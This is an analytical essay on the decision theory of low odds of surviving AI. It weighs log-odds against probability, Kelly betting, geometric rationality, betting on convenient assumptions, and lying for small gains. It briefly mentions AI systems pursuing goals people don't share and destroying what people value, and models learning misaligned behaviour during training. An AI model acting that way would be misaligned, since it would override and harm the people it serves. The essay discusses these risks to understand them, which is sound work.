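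Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than a modest good for certain. Hayden Wilkinson defended the view in 2022, and the usual argument for it is a chain of trades. Suppose a person can save 1,000 lives for certain, and somebody offers a 99.9% chance of saving 10,000 instead. That looks like a good trade. Each later offer also cuts the probability by a thousandth of its current value and multiplies the lives by ten. After about 13,800 trades that each seemed sensible, the person has exchanged the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving vastly more.

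Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argued that every way of dealing with such a chain has an unwelcome consequence. A person can accept all the trades and end up accepting the mugger's offer. They can refuse at some point, which means turning down a vastly larger good to avoid a minute increase in risk. Or they can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. People who would ignore any chance below 0.1% take the second option and have to explain why 0.1% is so much better than 0.0999%.

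This is some help to those who want to keep working at very low odds, but Yudkowsky could not accept every trade, since he rejects paying the mugger. He may be able to defend such work without doing so. He described the original puzzle as one about payoffs too large for the known universe to hold, which can grow faster than any reasonable doubt about the mugger. He did not think that ordinary claims about the physical world raise the puzzle. A 0.1% chance of saving 8.2 billion people involves a far smaller payoff.

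Another worry is how people arrive at the small number. In a discussion of the one-in-a-million proposal, one commenter suggested that people should take even a one-in-a-trillion chance at face value if it rests on good evidence, such as astronomers' records of asteroids, but heavily discount a chance that is more or less made up. No such record supports estimates of humanity's chance of surviving AI. A person who says 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and the comparison with malaria nets gives a different result at each end of that range.

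### If the danger does not pass

Bensinger told the commenter who wanted to enjoy the time left that the next few decades matter very little compared with the whole future of humanity. Counting future generations makes the stakes so much larger that even a very small chance seems worth pursuing. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that pessimists about risk are poorly placed to use this argument.

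His point comes from a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century, the same every time. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, and adding up all the centuries gives an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the later risks alone. The expected value rises to v(1 − (1 − f)r)/r, and the difference between the two is

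fv

Because the risk r has dropped out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life however dangerous the world is, and eliminating it is worth one century. If the risk is 99.9% in every century, doubling the chance of surviving this one cuts the risk by about a thousandth, so it is worth about a thousandth of a century. If humanity did survive, it would face the same 99.9% risk in the next century.

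The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of getting through the arrival of advanced AI, and faces a much lower risk in each century after that. Doubling the 0.1% then adds a thousandth of v/r, where r is the later risk per century. If r is 20%, the gain is worth half of one percent of a century. If r is 0.01%, it is worth ten centuries. Yudkowsky's picture fits this case, because he thought the first safe AGI would have to be powerful enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous one, and such a system might also keep later risks low. But that is a further assumption, and the risks would have to stay low for a very long time for the future to outweigh the present by as much as Bensinger supposed.

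Thorstad's argument does not affect the 8 million expected lives, because those people are alive now. The argument matters most when the chance of survival is far below 0.1%. At one in a million, doubling the chance saves about 8,200 expected lives, less than one for each of 10,000 safety workers. A person who thinks the odds are that bad and still prefers safety work to malaria nets is counting the lives of future generations, and so assuming that humanity has to survive the danger only once.

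## Whether log-odds are the right thing to maximise

Someone who agrees that small gains in humanity's chance of survival are worth pursuing can still ask why they should be counted in log-odds. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took Yudkowsky to mean that the right thing to do is to "maximize the log odds of humanity's survival". Several readers of the 2022 post wondered whether that differs from maximising the chance of survival.

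For a single choice between actions with known effects, maximising log-odds and maximising probability favour the same action, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises. If three plans would give humanity a 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.5% chance of survival, their log-odds are −9.96, −8.96 and −7.64 bits, and the last plan is best on either measure, though the relative sizes of the gaps between plans differ.

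One reader asked why Yudkowsky hadn't simply used maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without an existential catastrophe. Another thought the proposal was maxipok with some added advice for people at very low odds. This advice doesn't depend on using log-odds. People in that position should distrust plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance, such as starting a world war to get a 2% chance of aligning AI, because most such plans come from wishful thinking. They should also value projects that can't save the world alone but would help a good plan succeed if someone found one.

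### Averaging over uncertain outcomes

The two measures can disagree when an action's outcome is uncertain, as Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, pointed out in a comment under the post. She compared a fixed 0.5% chance of survival with a 50/50 lottery between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The lottery could be a plan that depends on whether a particular government signs a treaty.

The lottery's overall chance of survival is 0.55%. If 100,000 planets chose it, about 550 would survive, compared with about 500 if they all chose the flat 0.5%. Averaging the log-odds reverses the ranking. A 0.1% chance is −9.96 bits and a 1% chance is −6.63 bits, so the average is −8.30, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. The flat 0.5% is −7.64 bits. A person who maximises average log-odds would therefore choose the flat 0.5%, even though fewer planets would survive.

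Taylor also noticed that, given the same facts, the answer depends on when the person takes the logarithm. Someone who combines the two branches into an overall 0.55% before converting to log-odds prefers the lottery, while someone who converts each branch and then averages prefers the flat 0.5%.

She called this incoherent because it breaks the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions for rational preferences between gambles, which people usually state as four:

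- **Completeness:** a person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't change which one is better.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) explains where the values come from. If a person is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of A and a 1/4 chance of C, then B lies three-quarters of the way from C to A on that person's scale. Utilities built this way are linear in probability, so each additional percentage point of survival is worth the same.

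The independence axiom rules out choosing the flat 0.5%. The axioms treat a lottery over chances as equal to a single gamble with the same overall chance, so the choice is between a 0.55% and a 0.5% chance of survival. Both options contain a 0.5% chance of survival and a 99.45% chance of extinction. In the remaining 0.05%, the first option gives survival and the second gives extinction. Independence allows a person to ignore the shared part, so anyone who prefers survival to extinction must choose 0.55%.

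### Paying not to know

Taylor thought that a person who maximises average log-odds might also avoid learning facts that bear on survival. Suppose humanity's overall chance is 0.55%, and a free test would show whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%, which are equally likely. Without the test, the log-odds are −7.50 bits. With it, they will be either −9.96 or −6.63, an average of −8.30, so the person expects to lose 0.8 bits by taking the test. To avoid it, they would accept a cut in the chance of survival from 0.55% to about 0.32%.

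Someone maximising log-odds might even refuse information that saves lives. Suppose a bad result would let researchers change course and raise the 0.1% to 0.15%. The test then raises humanity's overall chance from 0.55% to 0.575%, but the average log-odds after it are −8.00, still below the −7.50 without it. Someone maximising the probability of survival would run the test, and would never have a reason to avoid free information, since they could always ignore it. Refusing the test also goes against the honesty that the post asks for.

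People often defend the axioms with money pumps, sequences of trades in which someone who breaks an axiom pays repeatedly to end up where they started. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, these arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. Taylor's example doesn't depend on those assumptions, because giving up two-fifths of humanity's remaining chance of surviving in order to avoid a test result is a bad trade for anyone whose aim is survival.

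She allowed that log-odds could make sense for evaluating a policy that someone chooses now. If a person works out the overall chance once, converts it to log-odds and sticks to the policy, the inconsistency goes away, and maximising log-odds becomes the same as maximising the chance of survival.

### Below and above 50%

These results follow because the graph of log-odds against probability is concave below 50%. Each extra percentage point there adds fewer bits than the one before. The average log-odds of a spread of chances in that range are therefore lower than the log-odds of the average chance, so a person who maximises average log-odds prefers a known chance to a spread with the same average. Taylor mistakenly calls the logarithm convex in her comment, but her conclusion is right at the low chances she was discussing.

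Above 50% the graph is convex and the bias reverses. An even lottery between 99% and 99.9% has an overall survival chance of 99.45%, but its average log-odds correspond to 99.68%. Someone who averages log-odds would choose it over a guaranteed 99.5% chance, and so accept a higher risk of catastrophe. Near 50% the graph is almost straight, so the distortion is small. An even lottery between 30% and 50% counts as 39.6% instead of 40%.

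In *Allais Malaise*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a percentage point of survival has the same value whatever the starting probability. He imagined a person who will die without a drink and can pay fifteen cents more for a vending machine that is one percentage point more likely to work. Someone who would pay to go from 99% to 100%, he wrote, would also pay to go from 74% to 75%. He did use a logarithm for money, which he called the standard assumption and which implies preferring an even gamble between $24,000 and $26,000 to one between $20,000 and $30,000. His 2008 position is therefore hard to reconcile with treating log-odds of survival as what ultimately matters.

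### The gambler's bankroll

Yudkowsky replied to Taylor by comparing the use of log-odds to how a sensible gambler manages money. If a bet doubles the stake 51% of the time and loses it otherwise, staking everything raises expected wealth by 2%, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth would do it every time. After ten rounds, expected wealth is 22% higher than at the start, but the gambler has a 0.12% chance of holding 1,024 times the original sum and a 99.88% chance of being bankrupt.

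Now suppose the gambler stakes a fraction f of the bankroll each time. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, about 51% will be wins, so the typical growth per bet is

(1 + f)^0.51 × (1 − f)^0.49

This is highest when f = 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%. Gamblers call this the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the method in 1956. It also maximises the average logarithm of the bankroll. Expected wealth rises only 0.4% over ten bets, but ten losses in a row would cost the gambler just 18% of the bankroll.

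A commenter on *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic* pointed out that the Kelly stake doesn't break the axioms. Money is an outcome, and the axioms let people value outcomes as they like, including by their logarithm. The axioms don't allow this for a chance of survival, because it is itself a probability.

Yudkowsky answered that log-odds are a guide for the short run, when the chance of success is low. A commenter in the same exchange similarly wrote, "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities", while in the short term people collect log-odds until they are off the low end of the curve. Yudkowsky said a gambler should behave like this if they expect more chances to multiply their bankroll, don't expect chances to win a fixed sum, and will reach a point where extra money hardly matters if the bets go well for long enough.

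Later gains that add a fixed number of percentage points, rather than bits, change how much a bit gained today raises the final chance of survival. Suppose someone can raise humanity's chance from 0.1% to 0.2% now. If later projects will add nine more bits, today's bit raises the final chance from 34% to 51%. If a later treaty will instead add ten percentage points whatever the chance is by then, today's bit raises the final chance from 10.1% to 10.2%.

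Just as there is a limit to how much money is useful, the chance of survival can't exceed 100%. A reckless plan might have a 51% chance of doubling the odds of survival and a 49% chance of reducing them to zero. If humanity starts with a 0.1% chance of survival and tries ten such plans in a row, there is a 0.12% chance that all ten succeed, and that would raise the chance of survival only to 50.6%. The overall chance of survival is therefore 0.06%, which is worse than doing nothing.

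With fewer plans, though, the reckless approach does better. Trying five gives an overall chance of 0.107%. This advantage depends on knowing each plan's odds quite precisely, since a true success rate of 49% instead of 51% would lower the figure to 0.088%.

The bankroll argument is therefore strongest for people who expect many more opportunities. The commenter on Kelly betting thought the rule should gradually give way to ordinary utility maximisation as the rounds run out. With the 51% bet, a gambler who stakes 2% of their bankroll each time would typically need about 35,000 bets to raise the odds from 1:999 to even. With a 60% bet and the matching 20% stake, it would take about 340. Humanity may not get that many tries before someone builds AGI, and Yudkowsky expected only a handful of projects that would add a few more bits.

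### Gains that people can foresee

The bankroll reply did not fully convince Taylor. She wrote that anyone who expected to gain log-odds through repeated bets should raise their estimate of survival immediately, because a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence.

Suppose someone says that the chance of survival is 0.1%, but is also sure that nine later projects will each double the odds. Their estimate should be about 34%, and they can measure the value of one more project in percentage points, without logarithms. If they are unsure whether the later projects will happen, the chance that they won't should also lower the value of doubling the odds today.

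Taylor conceded that an estimate built from known causes might leave out such gains, because a general expectation of future progress is abstract and has no obvious physical support. She also thought that improving log-odds could be a good rule of thumb, and compared it to WalkSAT, a program for puzzles with many constraints. WalkSAT changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, although the aim is to satisfy them all. Some game-playing AI systems similarly learn from rewards for clearing levels, although the aim is to finish the game.

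This is a more modest role than Ladish's summary suggests. Log-odds then help people recognise progress when the chance of success is too small for them to notice a change, but the goal is still to raise the probability. One reader found the distinction between short-term and long-term play so helpful that they thought it belonged in the post.

### What a bit is worth

Choosing a unit of progress doesn't determine how much to sacrifice for it. One reader of the post made this point by saying they measured their wealth in dollars but didn't value every dollar equally.

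Suppose a government is willing to spend $5,000 to save one expected life, and counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. One bit is worth about $41 billion to that government if it raises survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, and about $3.4 trillion if it raises survival from 10% to 18.2%. A fixed price per bit would be far too high in the first case or far too low in the second. People who agree that a project adds one bit can still disagree by a factor of 80 about its budget if they start from different estimates of survival.

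A commenter noted that many ways of slowing technology would make people's lives much worse, or mean that fewer people get to live. The commenter thought this might be worth considering in exchange for the whole future, but much less so for three more years. Measuring the gain in bits doesn't settle whether a delay is worth the harm, because that depends on how much probability the delay adds and what people lose in the meantime.

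There is an exception when a cost matters only to people who survive. The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a puzzle in which a person has to play Russian roulette with a six-shooter. Would they pay more to remove both bullets from a gun with two, or one bullet from a gun with four? Most people would pay more to remove both, but expected utility theory gives the same price for each if the player doesn't care about money after death.

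The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011) breaks the argument into a chain of four questions. Removing both bullets from a six-shooter that holds two eliminates a one-in-three risk of death, as does removing the only bullet from a three-shooter. Now suppose the player has a 50% chance of being executed at once and a 50% chance of facing the three-shooter. The player should still pay the same amount to remove the three-shooter's bullet, because an executed player has no use for the money. Here, removing that bullet lowers the overall risk of death from two-thirds to a half. Removing one bullet from a six-shooter with four lowers the risk by the same amount, so the player should pay the same for that too.

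In both versions of Zeckhauser's puzzle, the payment multiplies the chance of survival by 1.5. Under these assumptions, the most a person should pay depends only on that factor. Doubling a 0.1% chance of survival would then justify the same sacrifice as doubling a 10% chance. At low odds, doubling the chance adds about one bit of log-odds, so each bit would justify about the same sacrifice.

But most costs of safety work don't fit the assumption. Money spent on research can't also buy malaria nets or make the next ten years more enjoyable, and people lose those benefits whether or not AI later kills everyone. Only costs that people bear after the danger has passed, such as slower economic growth in a surviving world, come close to Zeckhauser's case.

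### Valuing the chance itself

In *Gambling with Death*, Stefánsson (2017) defends people who would pay more to remove both bullets. He thinks expected utility theory is too strict about which attitudes to risk are rational because of its linearity, which means that a given change in the risk of a bad outcome has the same value whatever the initial risk. If he is right, a person who values a percentage point of survival differently at different levels need not be irrational.

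Stefánsson's view builds on a theory he developed with Bradley, in which people can care about chances as well as outcomes. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley examine the contrary principle, chance neutrality, which holds that once a person knows whether something happened, how likely it was should make no practical difference to them. They prove that linearity follows from chance neutrality together with the widely accepted principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances. Someone who rejects chance neutrality can therefore reject linearity too.

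That is compatible with valuing survival in log-odds, but it is not a reason to do so. The table applies the log-odds scale to a six-shooter. Each row shows the removal of one bullet, which raises the chance of survival by 16.7 percentage points.

| Bullets before and after | Chance of survival before and after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0% to 16.7% | Infinite |
| 5 to 4 | 16.7% to 33.3% | 1.32 |
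| 4 to 3 | 33.3% to 50% | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 50% to 66.7% | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% to 83.3% | 1.32 |
| 1 to 0 | 83.3% to 100% | Infinite |

People may well value removing the last bullet from a revolver more than removing the third, but someone who valued survival in log-odds would pay any price to remove the last one, and few people who reject valuing survival linearly in probability would do that.

Stefánsson's theory also allows nonlinear attitudes only to objective chances, such as the chance that a revolver fires. It remains linear in subjective probabilities, meaning how confident a person is about facts they don't know. Estimates of humanity's survival are mostly subjective, since they reflect ignorance about how hard alignment is and what companies will do. Taylor raised a similar issue when she asked whether log-odds should treat quantum randomness the same way as not having worked out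 the consequences of what one already knows. If the 0.1% mainly reflects ignorance, Stefánsson's argument gives little support to valuing it in bits.

### Garrabrant's defence of averaging logarithms

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who has worked at MIRI, makes a broader case for logarithms. Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022) groups together several methods that maximise an average logarithm, including Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, in which people reach a fair agreement by maximising the product of their gains. *The Geometric Expectation* (2022) explains that this is the same as maximising a geometric mean, which comes from multiplying values instead of adding them. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 1% is about 0.32%, the figure that made Taylor's lottery lose.

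The usual argument for Kelly betting is that the people who use it end up with nearly all the money after enough rounds. Garrabrant offered a different reason, which he thinks applies even to a single bet. He compares a person's conflicting hypotheses to members of a group, and argues that the most confident member should not be able to gamble away everyone's share. He suspects that people evolved to think this way, and that the LessWrong community has talked itself out of a sound instinct.

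His approach requires a natural zero, because adding a constant to every value can change which option has the highest geometric mean. One commenter gave the example of a coin flip that pays either $0.01 or $100. The geometric mean of the prizes is $1, which makes the flip look nearly worthless. For someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of their total wealth after the flip is about $1,049, so the flip is worth about $49. The second calculation is sensible because it measures wealth from bankruptcy, a gambler's real zero.

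Survival has no equally obvious quantity to average. If people count survivors, extinction has a value of zero, so any chance of extinction makes the geometric mean zero and every plan with a survival chance below 100% equally bad. Taking the geometric mean of the chances of survival avoids this, but using the chances of catastrophe would be as reasonable. That would favour spread in the chances, which the first method penalises. Log-odds combine the two methods, so they penalise spread below 50% and favour it above. The case for Kelly betting gives no reason to want that reversal.

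Garrabrant doesn't accept that a rational person must maximise expected utility. He says the arguments for doing so assume that people should revise their preferences whenever they learn something. He rejects that assumption because of a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone it expected to hand over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a person would want to be someone who pays, even though paying only loses them $100 once the coin has landed tails. This is a reason to choose a policy in advance and keep to it. But as Taylor observed, someone who ranks policies by the log-odds of their overall chance of success is just maximising that chance.

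He wrote at the end of the series that his theory was not a complete framework and that he didn't know where the zero points should come from. *Unpacking geometric rationality* rebuilds the theory from small pieces, because its author found the original explanation hard to follow.

Garrabrant also discussed near-certain doom, citing Yudkowsky's post. He noted that people who expect to fail by default are drawn to big gambles, since only luck can save them. He replied that if everything really is doomed, humanity's best hope is that the pessimists are somehow wrong, and in that case nobody should want mistaken people taking large risks on their own. But someone who cares only about the plain probability of survival can accept this argument too, because a gamble that ruins the more hopeful possibilities lowers that probability.

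## Why the argument forbids betting on a convenient assumption

If humanity is doomed unless some assumption X holds, it can seem sensible to act as if X is true, because nothing anyone does matters if X is false. X might be that alignment turns out to be easy, or that somebody's clever scheme will work.

A commenter on the 2022 post, an MIT computer science student, reasoned this way. The student was choosing a career along with two friends, and the post had persuaded two of the three not to work on AI. The student thought that trying was hopeless if Yudkowsky was right, so their only hope was that he was wrong and the field was "somewhat ridiculous or easily solved". Paul Christiano, whose own schemes the post had dismissed, replied. He pointed out that many people in the field consider Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, but he agreed that people who find the arguments for doom convincing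 should work on improving the log-odds of survival and shouldn't start living in a fantasy. He considered assuming that the whole problem isn't real an extreme example of what the post criticised.

### The case for betting on the hopeful model

A more careful person could keep their beliefs and ask only where their effort would do the most good. Suppose they give 90% weight to a grim model, in which humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and 10% weight to a hopeful model, in which it has a 30% chance. They can work on a project that adds one bit to the log-odds of survival only if the grim model is right, or on one that adds one bit only if the hopeful model is right.

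| Project | Overall chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.09% | | |
| One bit if the grim model is right | 3.18% | 0.09 | 0.9 bits |
| One bit if the hopeful model is right | 4.7% | 1.6 | 0.1 bits |

One bit raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% in the grim model and from 30% to 46% in the hopeful one. After weighting, the hopeful project still adds 18 times as much probability. Averaging log-odds reverses the ranking, because a bit counts the same in both models and only the weights matter. One commenter noticed this difference and suspected that the logarithmic scale was a way to justify working on alignment even with almost no chance of success.

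Measuring progress in log-odds doesn't justify choosing the grim project, however. Taylor had shown that people who maximise average log-odds will sometimes accept a lower chance of survival, and anyone who converts the overall chances in the table to log-odds will also prefer the hopeful project. The result doesn't depend much on the 10% either, because the hopeful project comes out ahead as long as the person gives the hopeful model more than about 0.6% weight. Yudkowsky therefore needed other reasons for rejecting the bet, and he gave several.

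### Yudkowsky's replies

His most fundamental reason was that people in worlds where humanity survives don't bet on a convenient assumption. He imagined survivors who faced their awful situation and tried to improve their chances until their model turned out to be wrong in some helpful way. He thought the helpful surprise was much less likely to be one that somebody had already chosen to count on.

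A person may be 10% confident that something will make the problem easier but much less confident in any particular candidate. Suppose the hopeful 10% consists of ten separate ways the grim model could be wrong, each with 1% weight and a 30% chance of survival. A scheme that adds one bit in just one of these cases raises the overall chance of survival by 0.16 percentage points. If it also removes one bit in each of the other nine, those losses lower the overall chance by 1.1 points, for a net loss of nearly one point.

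Yudkowsky also thought that people who make one such assumption go on to make more. They meet another unpleasant fact, tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away too. If they make five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is about 0.03%. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he wrote, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever".

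The arithmetic supports a slightly different limit. A single bit can add at most about 17 percentage points, at a starting chance of about 41%. In a world that requires two independent assumptions with a 10% chance each, one bit adds at most 0.17 points overall, which is still more than the 0.09 points from the grim project. With three such assumptions, it adds at most 0.017. So a person with these numbers could sometimes justify two assumptions but never three. Yudkowsky said that people lose count of their assumptions, but someone can avoid this human error by writing down each assumption and multiplying the probabilities.

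His next reply was about schemes that look promising on paper. He expected alignment to be like rocket prototyping or computer security but worse, because nobody can fully test a system under the extreme conditions it will face until it faces them. He would give a scheme that seemed certain to work, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and a scheme that seemed to have a 40% chance no chance at all.

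A discount like this could reverse the ranking only if it were large. Halving the value of the hopeful project would still leave it nine times better than the grim one. Work aimed at the grim model is also untested and addresses a harder problem, so a fair discount has to apply to both projects. The reply is therefore strongest against a single scheme that is worthless unless it fully works, and weaker against ordinary research that happens to be more useful if alignment is easy. Yudkowsky supported his figures with comparisons to other fields and gave no data on how often such schemes fail.

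Finally, he thought that desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. Such schemes also take resources from more realistic work. This is mostly a claim about the kind of person who makes these plans, but harm also affects the calculation, especially if the hopeful model is right. The grim model contributes only 0.09 points to the overall chance of survival, so a project that ruined humanity's chances there would reduce the overall chance by less than the hopeful project raises it. Losing one bit in the hopeful model lowers it by 1.2 points. Anyone proposing a desperate scheme should therefore worry most about its side effects in the world where it is supposed to work.

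Yudkowsky called all this the elaborate argument from expected utility, and thought people with a feeling for dignity would reach the same answer faster. He disputed the numbers people put into the calculation, not the method. If someone has allowed for harm and overconfidence and still finds the hopeful project better, they have a reason to choose it, provided they still believe the grim model is 90% likely. A commenter who tried to restate the post's advice left some room for this. The commenter wrote that researchers should prefer ideas that would help in many scenarios, and if they can't find any, they should avoid plans that need several miracles and rely on one that is unusually likely.

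### Conditions that every success must meet

Ladish's proposed alternative to "dying with dignity" came from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. The player works out which cards those are and plays as if one of them is coming. Ladish admitted that this framing risked encouraging people to bet on convenient assumptions. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* he distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. He thought any successful plan would probably need several things to go right, and that a person could reasonably work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely.

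The mathematics supports this distinction. Suppose again that humanity survives only if researchers detect the danger, know a remedy and see rival companies hold back. A researcher working on the remedy can assume the other two conditions when choosing a project, because without them humanity dies whatever the researcher does. Doubling the chance of a remedy doubles the overall chance of survival, and the researcher finds the same factor of two by considering only worlds where the other steps succeed.

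If humanity could also survive in some other way, assuming that a particular training method will turn out to be safe is different from assuming a necessary condition for survival. Someone who assumes it anyway ignores some of the worlds in which people survive, and may make those worlds less likely. Few conditions are as clearly necessary as the ones in this example, and people attached to a scheme will easily persuade themselves that survival depends on it.

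Several readers thought Ladish's card-game comparison hid this problem. A *Magic* player can often work out every card that would help (their "outs"), while nobody can list all the ways humanity might survive AI. One commenter recommended imagining someone screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS!!" until it sank in. The commenter argued that people who act on the only escape they can see implicitly assume that nobody else has found or will find another, and that they can ruin the others without noticing.

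Another commenter thought that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go better than expected, ordinary good play beats almost any special plan. A third, who took a high p(doom) seriously, pictured 100 people playing to their outs separately and often working at cross-purposes. Ladish conceded that he did not know of any outs, but he thought it a bigger problem that too few people were trying to come up with good plans, and he worried that Yudkowsky's approach discouraged people from trying.

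The card game also leaves out what a person might have to sacrifice to win. A narrow win in *Magic* is always better than a loss, so the player doesn't need to know how likely the best out is to work. One reader pointed out that a drastic or expensive action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the chance of survival by 2%, but not if it improved it by 0.02%. If these are percentage points and we count only people alive today, the first improvement is worth about 164 million expected lives and the second about 1.6 million. Someone who decides to take the best available out, whatever it is, never considers whether the improvement justifies the pain.

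### Staying with the hard version of the problem

About a year after the post, some people were using "playing to your outs" to mean acting as if alignment is easy, because humanity is doomed if it isn't. One reader said this was why they had objected to the phrase when Ladish proposed it. They were commenting on Tamsin Leake's essay *continue working on hard alignment don't give up*. Leake had a research plan intended for the hard version of the problem, in which powerful AI systems, unless somebody prevents it, pursue goals that people don't share and destroy everything people value along the way.

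Leake accepted that people should multiply the probability that alignment is hard by the value they can secure if it is, and compare the result with the same product for the case where alignment is easy. Leake thought the hard case won because it was likely enough and the plan for it was workable enough. With the numbers in the table, a project would have to raise the chance of survival in the grim model from 0.1% to about 1.9%, a gain of more than four bits, to match one bit in the hopeful model. Leake's conclusion therefore depends on having a good plan for the hard problem, and someone without one could do the same multiplication and switch to working on the easy case.

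Leake also argued that people should cooperate with their "counterfactual selves", the versions of themselves who might have been in a different situation. One way to understand this is as a division of labour between possible worlds. If people work on the hard version of alignment when they see evidence that it is hard, and on the easy version when they see evidence that it is easy, somebody does the right work in each world. If everybody works on the easy version regardless of the evidence, nobody is prepared in the worlds where alignment is hard.

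In a later exchange, however, Leake pointed out that the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact, so it doesn't vary between timelines. People who bet on alignment being easy can't claim to be saving the timelines in which it is easy, because if it is hard, it is hard in all of them. This doesn't change the calculation for someone who maximises the chance of survival, since a 10% chance that a logical claim is true has the same weight as a 10% chance of rain. Leake still favoured multiplying the probabilities by the values, and still thought the calculation favoured the hard version.

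Some readers rejected the premise. One said they weren't playing to an out, because the world didn't look like one in which alignment is hard. They were encouraged by a method that builds human preferences into a language model's initial training instead of adding them afterwards. Another reader leaned the same way but doubted that the method would still work once developers trained such a model further to act as an autonomous agent. Someone who becomes hopeful because of evidence is not making a convenient assumption, even if the evidence later turns out to be weak. That evidence is still hard to interpret. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, AI companies have already seen models learn badly misaligned behaviour during training, but have so far met only the easy version of that problem.

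### Why low odds call for honesty

Yudkowsky refused to reassure the public with falsehoods partly because lies from good people would make their words worthless as signals. By Bayes' rule, a statement is evidence only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true. Suppose a researcher always announces a breakthrough when there is one. If the researcher also announces one in a thousandth of the cases when there isn't, the announcement provides about ten bits of evidence. If the researcher lies in half of those cases, it provides one bit, and if the researcher lies in all of them, it provides none.

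A commenter thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated, since people don't always notice when somebody has deceived them, and few would refuse to do business with a man because he lied to his child about the death of the family dog. Another commenter answered that it matters which subjects a person is willing to lie about. Nobody learns much, for example, by asking prisoners on death row whether they are innocent. If people working on AI risk were known to lie whenever the stakes were high enough, listeners would have reason to doubt nearly everything they said about it, because the stakes are always high.

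One reader applied this standard to Yudkowsky, saying they would consider his closing April Fool's answer a lie if he really thought the situation was so desperate. He replied that a lie is meant to deceive, so saying "I'm a teapot" to people who know better is not a lie. Another reader doubted that 90% of the audience had understood the joke.

He also argued that the low odds were a reason for restraint. He asked why anyone would break their moral rules if doing so won't save the world, and declared, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He considered himself relatively safe to be near while the world was ending, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would really save the world, and he thought no such act would.

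This argument measures gains in percentage points. A person near the bottom of the curve does gain much less by breaking a rule, because each bit of log-odds adds so little probability there. But the same small gain is supposed to justify spending careers on the problem, so it is hard to see why it is too small to justify a lie. The argument therefore depends on Yudkowsky's other claim, that immoral acts wouldn't produce the gain at all.

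He illustrated that claim with a bank robbery. Some people, asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, immediately think about insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and the damage to trust. Others see only the poor people with more money, and treat every objection as an argument against judging acts by their consequences. Yudkowsky thought that the second group should stop calculating expected utility and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

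One commenter, who favoured riskier strategies, objected that dignity exists only in human minds and that "Nature grades us upon what happens, not how hard we try." The commenter argued that people should break moral rules if doing so offers even an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Counting only people alive today, that chance is worth about 82,000 expected lives, so the position can't be dismissed as indifference to morality. Another commenter replied that most people's estimates of such tiny gains are wrong, and that acts they expect to help often do harm.

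If the possible harm is the same size as the hoped-for gain, the act is worthless once it is as likely to backfire as to succeed. One reader of Ladish's essay thought that questionable or complicated plans in general are as likely to backfire as to succeed. The harm could also be much larger than the gain. Suppose humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival, and a failed act would discredit honest researchers and cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.09%. That loss is ten times the 1 in 100,000 that the person hoped to gain, so the act is a mistake if the risk of backfiring is greater than 1 in 11.

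Nobody in the discussion measured how often such estimates have the wrong sign. One commenter also suspected that people sometimes cite unintended consequences as an excuse. People who feel uncomfortable about breaking a rule can stop looking for side effects once they find enough bad ones, just as the inventor of a scheme stops after finding enough good ones.

The best example in the thread of a plan that lowered the odds of survival involved no rule-breaking. According to one commenter, people in the LessWrong community helped persuade Elon Musk in 2014 that AI was dangerous. He gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which works on such risks, but he also helped create OpenAI, and many in the community consider its founding one of the most damaging things anyone has done in the field. If honest persuasion can backfire this badly, any plan might do harm, which is a reason for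 caution about all of them. Lying carries the added risk that people may stop believing the liar.

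## What an unforeseen miracle is and how one prepares for it

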